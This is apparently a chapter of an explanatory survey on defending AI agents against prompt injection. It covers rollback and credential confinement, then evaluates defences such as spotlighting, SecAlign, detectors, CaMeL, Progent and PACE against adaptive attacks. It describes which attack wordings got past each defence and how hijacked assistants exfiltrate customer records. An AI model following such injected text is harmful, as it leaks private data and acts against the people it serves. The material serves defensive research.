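### A deleted email and a sent email

The runtime has no administrator access to a service such as Gmail, so it can't restore the mail server to an earlier state. Patil and colleagues suggest that it save a copy of an email before deleting it. The agents in Ma and colleagues' study skipped their backups, but the model can't skip this one if every deletion goes through the runtime, because the runtime makes the copy. The copies form a second store of private mail, which the company has to protect and eventually delete.

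An email can be recalled only for a short time after it is sent, so GoEx falls back on damage confinement. For example, a user might let the assistant read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues compare this to someone who accepts the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but won't give an agent access to their bank account.

GoEx also limits which services an agent can reach for each request. It searches the request for service names and releases only the matching credentials, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give access to a bank. Because the search matches exact text, a request that mentions the bank only to rule it out could still release the bank's credential, though developers can substitute a better rule.

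| Action | What the runtime does first | Can it restore the old state? | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database write | Holds the transaction open | Yes, until the commit | Other users may have to wait |
| Deleted email | Saves a copy | Yes, if the copy is complete | A second store of private mail |
| Sent email | Limits the services and actions available | No | The recipient has the message |

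Damage confinement doesn't prevent the mistake in GoEx's opening example. The user asked for an email to their boss, so the runtime releases the email credential, and the assistant can still use it to write to the wrong person. Removing permission to send would prevent the mistake, but it would also block the email the user wanted. Checking the recipient against the request, or holding the message for a few minutes, would help more.

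### Placeholder credentials

GoEx also tries to keep credentials away from the model, which may run on another company's servers. It replaces a real API key in the prompt with a dummy, so the model writes its call without receiving the real one. The real keys stay in a store on the user's device, and GoEx retrieves only those needed for the current action. For example, sending a lunch invitation requires the email token but not the bank token.

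The protection is weaker for services that use OAuth. GoEx saves the access token in a file, tells the model where the file is, and makes it available in the container that runs the model's code. The token never enters the model's context, but a program that the model writes can read the file. If the container has open network access, the program could also send the token elsewhere, so it is safer for the runtime to add the token after the request leaves the container.

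Placeholders also protect only credentials that pass through the runtime. PocketOS's token was in an ordinary file on the computer, where the agent could find it without going through a credential store.

### When a check afterwards comes too late

Whether to check before or after an action depends on how much harm remains once the runtime has undone it. Let *b* be the cost of a check beforehand and *a* the cost of one afterwards. If a share *p* of actions is wrong, undoing one costs *u*, and the harm that remains costs *h*, checking afterwards is cheaper when

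*b* − *a* > *p* · (*u* + *h*)

Suppose checking an action beforehand costs €1 of an employee's time, checking it afterwards costs €0.25, and 1% of actions are wrong. Checking afterwards saves €0.75 per action. If each mistake is a database write that costs €5 to roll back and leaves no harm, mistakes cost an average of €0.05 per action, so checking afterwards is better. If each mistake sends customer records to a stranger and causes €10,000 of harm, the average is at least €100 per action, and the company should check first.

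The calculation assumes that both checks catch every mistake, but people who approve hundreds of actions a day will miss some. This strengthens Patil and colleagues' case for reversible actions. Reversibility doesn't help with leaks, though, because deleting a message from the sender's mailbox doesn't remove it from the recipient's or make the recipient forget it. Ma and colleagues make the same objection to checking results when the action itself discloses private records. Patil and colleagues accept that checking afterwards isn't always preferable, although their example is an audit report, where the process matters as much as the result.

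*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which the runtime can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. ToolLLM's search backtracks only in the context. *Revisable by Design* also claims that an action that leaves the world unchanged never needs a rollback. This is true of a look-up in the company's own database, but not of a web request that carries a customer's details in its address, because the request discloses them. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore treats disclosure explicitly when it sorts tool calls by whether they can be undone.

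A runtime could use such a classification to let reversible calls run and ask a person about the rest, but it would need reliable information about each tool. MCP lets a tool's developer mark the tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* points out that these marks are trustworthy only if their source is. They also leave out which call reverses the action, who may make that call and how long the service keeps deleted data. For PocketOS, deleted data could be kept for 48 hours or not at all.

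## Defences and what they cost

Once the office assistant has emailed the customer list to a stranger, the company can't undo it, so it has to prevent the email from being sent. It can try to make the model ignore hostile text, or it can limit what the assistant can do when the model follows such text anyway. Both approaches block some legitimate work, and in published tests the strongest defences often reduced the number of completed tasks the most.

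### Making the model resist

The simplest defence is a warning in the prompt not to follow instructions in tool results. In *prompt sandwiching*, the runtime also repeats the user's request after the tool result, so that the model reads it last. *Spotlighting* marks the text so that the model can tell trusted parts from untrusted ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that both work very well against AgentDojo's standard attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

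Other defences change the model. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels and fine-tunes the model to follow only the instruction channel (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, 2026). SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that do the user's task over answers that follow injected instructions. Meta's version of SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo.

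A detector is a small classifier that reads each tool result before the model does and blocks anything that resembles an injection. One detector, PIGuard, was trained to avoid false alarms on harmless text that contains typical attack words. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that PIGuard stopped the standard AgentDojo attack completely on every model they tested.

MELON runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the user's request probably wasn't the reason for it, so MELON flags the tool result as hostile.

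### When the attacker adapts

Standard benchmark attacks use fixed wording, but a real attacker can try different wording when the first attempt fails. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere therefore adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

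Every attack followed the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the most promising texts and improving them. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient method used the model's internal calculations to find changes that brought it closer to the desired output.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model made five attempts per session, with 32 sessions for each case, and the researchers trained it on the scores.
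- In a search, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another rated the results from 1 to 10.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences tested. Against Meta's SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from the reported 2% to 96%.

| Defence | Success of adaptive attacks | What worked |
|---|---|---|
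| Spotlighting | Above 95% | The same kinds of text as without the defence |
| Prompt sandwiching | Above 95% | Presenting the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task |
| StruQ | Every case tested | Imitating the developer's instructions |
| Protect AI's detector | Above 90% | Wording the attack as a company record-keeping rule |
| MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows its design | Telling the model to ignore the instructions when its task is a summary |

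PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other detectors, but 71% still succeeded. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

These attackers could try many times, and when searching for ways past a detector, they saw its confidence score after each attempt. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their results therefore don't show how much work an ordinary criminal would need.

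### What a partial defence is worth

AutoDojo tests a weaker attacker. A language model rewrites the hostile text over six rounds. Its only feedback is how many user tasks each version hijacked, and it isn't told which defence the agent uses. Without a defence, 52.4% of these attacks succeeded against an agent running GPT-4o mini. The rate was 33.4% with DataFilter (which removes suspicious passages), 28.0% with PIGuard and 15.4% with Protect AI's detector. So a defence may stop many attempts by a weaker attacker even if a determined one can break it. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a wider defence.

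How much this helps depends on whether anyone reacts to failed attempts. Let *p* be the chance that a hostile email succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failed one leads the company to block the attacker. If the attacker keeps sending emails, the chance of success before being blocked is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) · *d*)

With *d* at 20%, lowering *p* from 50% to 5% cuts the attacker's chance from 83% to 21%. If nobody looks at failed attempts, *d* is zero and the attacker eventually succeeds whether *p* is 50% or 5%. The formula assumes each email has the same chance of success, but an adaptive attacker improves with practice.

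Two filters, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector, also reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed text that the agent needed. A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the defence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time when the agent had no defence.

Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. Without a defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 43.3% of tasks where the user specified everything, such as a change to a stated address. The rate rose to 63.9% where the agent had to find a detail, such as the amount on a bill, and to 87.5% where the user left the action to outside text, such as a to-do list on a web page. With PIGuard, the difference was still there, as adapted attacks got past it in 17.3% of fully specified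 tasks and 54.2% of those that left the action open. When an agent is supposed to take its tasks from a document, an attacker can write the injection as another ordinary task.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Read-only database accounts, sandboxes, access tokens with narrow permissions and the ability to undo actions limit the damage no matter what text the model follows. Another group of defences keeps hostile text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed giving untrusted text only to a *quarantined* model that has no tools, while a separate *privileged* model receives the user's request and can call tools.

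Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between the privileged and quarantined models. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, the quarantined model writes one, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2` and displays it to the user. The privileged model works only with the two names, so an instruction in the email can't trigger a tool call, though it may spoil the summary.

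Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that hostile text can still change the arguments of a planned call, a weakness HuggingGPT's fixed plans also had. For example, if a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, text in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead.

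IsolateGPT, first published in 2024, runs each third-party application with its own model and memory. A central hub passes requests between applications after asking the user for permission. This prevents a plugin description like AMZPRO's from affecting answers from other plugins. IsolateGPT's developers reported that isolation added less than 30% to the running time for three quarters of their test queries. But an application that both reads hostile email and sends replies can still do harm on its own.

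In June 2025, 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations collected such designs in a paper that Willison (2025) reviewed in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. They describe six patterns:

- The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results.
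- The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside text.
- Separate model runs each read one document and return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no.
- One model plans and another reads, as in Willison's proposal.
- The model writes a program in advance, and an interpreter runs it under security rules.
- The runtime removes text from the context once the model no longer needs it.

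Each pattern restricts what the agent can do, and the researchers accept that agents built this way can't solve arbitrary tasks. That limit may not matter to a company whose assistant only answers invoice questions.

### CaMeL and the office assistant

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), short for "capabilities for machine learning", closes the gap in the two-model pattern by tracking where each piece of data came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describe how it works.

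The privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It receives the request but none of the emails or files the program will use. An interpreter runs the program line by line and calls the quarantined model whenever a step requires reading untrusted text. The interpreter also attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value to record its sources and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels, so an address taken from an email has the email's label. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the labels on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

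In the attack on the office assistant, the employee wanted a reply to a customer about an unpaid invoice, and the mailbox also contained the attacker's email. CaMeL could handle the request like this:

| Step in the plan | Result and label | Check before the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for this morning's emails | Two emails from outside senders | Always allowed |
| 2. Extract the customer's number and reply address with the quarantined model | 4417 and an address, both from outside senders | None, because the model has no tools |
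| 3. Look up unpaid invoices for that number | One invoice, which only staff and customer 4417 may read | Allowed, because it changes nothing |
| 4. Send the invoice details to the address | Confirmation | Allowed only if the database lists the address for customer 4417 |

The plan already exists when the quarantined model reads the hostile email, so the email can't add steps that collect all the customer records and send them out. The attacker can still try to make the quarantined model return a false reply address in step 2. With only the two-model pattern, the assistant would send the customer's invoice details to that address. CaMeL stops the reply at step 4 because the address isn't on record for customer 4417, and it can then refuse to send the reply or ask the employee.

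The same check would stop a reply to a genuine customer who writes from a new address. The company could let the employee approve such replies, but then the employee has to recognise the false ones.

CaMeL also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the company's own computers. The provider of the larger planning model then never receives the emails.

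### How many tasks CaMeL completes

The CaMeL paper first reported that the system completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, the figure Tallam and Miller (2025) cite in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. A revised version of the paper gives 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) therefore describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found a larger drop in performance in *PACE*, where they ran CaMeL with three newer models for comparison with their own defence.

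| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 62.6% | 35.1% | 48.0% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.7% | 60.0% | 99.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8% | 57.0% | 100% | 36.1% |

The attack rates are for the most successful group of attacks on each model. The two high rates for CaMeL are surprising, since *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version, though that version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Both comparisons come from developers of rival defences who had to adapt CaMeL to their own tests, so the results may understate its performance. But in AutoDojo, too, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall and reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

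Some of the disagreement may depend on whether the policies are active. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. A completion rate measured without the checks is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will perform when it has to enforce them.

The drop in task completion was largest on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. In the PACE study, CaMeL completed none of these tasks with two of the three models and 3.75% with the third, whereas undefended agents completed 63% to 75%. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), one reason is that a planner can't write the steps in advance if they are in a document it isn't allowed to read. For example, "Do what the customer asks in this email" is a normal request to an office assistant, but CaMeL has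 no safe way to plan it.

CaMeL also takes longer because it calls two models. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, estimate that having the quarantined model read ten emails could take more than ten seconds at the speed of GPT-4. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that in systems with several agents, protecting each agent separately substantially reduced the number of tasks completed. Extending the protection to communication between agents usually caused a smaller further reduction.

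### What CaMeL doesn't cover

CaMeL controls tool calls but doesn't check whether the text it returns is true. A hostile email can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and the user may act on it. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text passes that text to the planner.

The labels are only as reliable as the company's decisions about what to trust. Chang and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the organisation may send email that the system labels as trusted. Hostile text can also enter the agent's memory in one session and reappear in a later one as if it were the company's own guidance.

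Information can also leak through the plan's conditions. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "high", changes it to "low" if an account balance is small, and sends a message if the variable is still "high". When the balance is large, the program skips the change, so the variable keeps its public label and the message goes out. The recipient then learns something about the secret balance. However, the attacker can't write the plan, so this only works if the planner produces such a condition.

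Somebody also has to write and maintain a policy for each tool. Nikolaou and colleagues add that CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time and can't easily express rules about a whole task. Their example is a rule that anyone who opens an incident ticket must eventually close it:

Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket)))

The CaMeLoT extension translates the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take and checks the rule on all of them before any tool runs. If a path breaks the rule, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could stop after any number of rounds, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

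### Checking each call against the request

Progent keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model reads each result before choosing the next call. It derives a list of permitted calls from the user's request and can update it during the task. Adapted AutoDojo attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 7.7% of the time with Progent. The defence lowered the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points on any model.

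DRIFT also restricts the agent to a plan derived from the request, but uses a language model to judge whether instructions in tool results conflict with it. Adapted attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 6.4% of the time, slightly less often than with Progent. But the agent's task completion rate with DRIFT was 18 percentage points lower than with no defence on that model, and 25 points lower on Claude Haiku 4.5.

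Progent did worse on MCPTox, where the attack is in a tool's description. In the PACE study, the most successful group of attacks still worked 46.4% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna with Progent, compared with 86.9% without a defence.

PACE, a defence Li and colleagues propose, checks each call just before it runs, when its exact arguments are known. One check traces whether the call could let protected data or untrusted text reach a risky action. The other compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorises. Only the request can grant this authority, so a web page or tool description can't extend it. For example, if an employee asks for a reply to customer 4417, the request authorises one email to that customer but no export of the customer list.

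Li and colleagues tested the PACE defence on eight benchmarks with three models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, it reduced task completion by less than three percentage points. In a small test with adaptive attacks, 21 of 30 succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with PACE. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

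In a separate test on one model, using a sample of AgentDojo cases, either check alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero. But the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks: 76.8% with neither check, 64.6% with the authority check alone and 13.6% with the data-tracing check alone.

On a sample of AgentDyn tasks, the full system completed only half as many as an undefended agent, so the small loss on the full benchmarks doesn't hold for every mix of tasks. The version that Li and colleagues tested can also restore calls that the data-tracing check has blocked, so their proof about data paths doesn't cover every call it allows. PACE may miss protected data that the model has paraphrased or translated.

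Zhu and Wang similarly derive a short-lived certificate from each request and hide tools that the request doesn't justify. In 306 trials with real models, their system completed no unsafe action, but it still accepted unsafe drafts at rates of 9% to 27%. Removing these drafts also removed many legitimate ones. In such a system, a person has to recognise the unsafe drafts.

### Asking a person first

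An approval prompt works if the person reads it, understands it and knows the right action. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The CaMeL paper also lists user fatigue as a limit of its design. In his 2025 article, Willison points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt had recently fallen for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

The evidence so far is mostly arguments and individual cases like this one. It makes it plausible that people approve agent actions out of habit, but does not measure how often they approve harmful ones. An attacker can also encourage the habit, as Zhu and Wang describe, by producing so many plausible drafts that reviewers stop checking them carefully.

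Fewer and clearer approval prompts should help. Tallam and Miller suggest letting simple look-ups run after a basic check, asking for quick confirmation of changes within the user's own environment, and requiring stronger approval for payments and outside email. For the office assistant, a useful prompt would show the recipient's address and where it came from, because an employee asked only to approve "send reply" would see no sign of the attack.

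In October 2025, Meta proposed its "Agents Rule of Two" for deciding when an agent needs supervision. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

The office assistant has all three. The company could limit it to internal email, remove its access to customer data or allow it only to save drafts. If it needs all three, it needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. Willison's conditions for data theft are similar, but Meta's rule also covers agents that change things without sending data out. An agent that meets the rule may still delete files on an attacker's instructions.

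OWASP calls a related problem *excessive agency* in its list of risks for language-model applications, and attributes it to unnecessary functions, overly broad permissions or too much freedom to act without approval. An office assistant has unnecessary functions if its email tool can also delete messages, overly broad permissions if its database account can change records it only needs to read, and too much freedom if it sends customer data to new addresses without asking. According to Copty and colleagues, OWASP now also has a separate list for agents, which includes goal hijacking and tool misuse.

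### When legitimate work looks like an attack

Some guardrails look for attacks by measuring how much each source in the context influenced an action. They remove each source in turn and calculate how much less likely the action becomes. If outside text influenced the action more than the user's request did, they treat the action as suspicious.

Ahad and colleagues tested this idea on 24 matched cases. In each case, the user authorised the same action with the same effect, and only the source of one value changed. In their example of a payment to Alice, the account number came either from the user or from a legitimate look-up. Taking the value from the look-up made the action seem more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than switching to a payment the user hadn't authorised.

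Complete guardrails had similar problems. AgentWatcher, which uses a language model to judge influential text, cut attack success from 16% to 0%, but also cut task completion from 60% to 28%. AttriGuard, which tests whether an action still occurs when outside text has less control, blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of matching unauthorised ones. The difference may be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that a block by AttriGuard indicates an attack.

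AttriGuard still offered some protection. In live runs where outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred 2.9% of the time with AttriGuard and 24.3% without it. Companies can benefit from such a guardrail, but they shouldn't assume that every action it blocks came from an attacker.

A better check is whether the user authorised the payment to Alice, but this also requires a reliable way to establish that the account belongs to her. Copty and colleagues point out that the agent's purpose matters too. A security assistant analyses hostile instructions as part of its normal work, while a travel assistant has no reason to follow one.

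### The defences compared

The costs in the table come from different tests and models, so small differences between rows are not meaningful.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Cost in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and sandwiching | Standard attacks | More than 95% of strong adaptive attacks | Probably small, because they block nothing |
| Training with StruQ or SecAlign | Standard attacks | Nearly all strong adaptive attacks | Depends on how training affects the model's other skills |
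| PIGuard and Protect AI's detector | Standard attacks and some adaptive ones | Attacks worded as ordinary business text | A quarter to a half |
| Two-model pattern | Outside text that tries to choose tool calls | False values, such as a changed address | Not measured, but it can't do tasks whose steps are in outside text |
| CaMeL | The same, plus forbidden uses of data | False answers, leaks through conditions, mistakes in policies | 7 percentage points in its developers' test, 16 to 27 in the PACE study, nearly all tasks on AgentDyn |
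| Progent | Calls that don't fit the request | Many attacks through tool descriptions | Up to 7 percentage points |
| PACE | Effects that the request doesn't authorise | Some paraphrased data and effects hidden inside tools | Under 3 percentage points on full benchmarks, half of the tasks in one sample |
| Approval prompts | Harmful actions that the reviewer notices | Actions approved out of habit | None if the reviewer judges correctly, but each prompt takes time |
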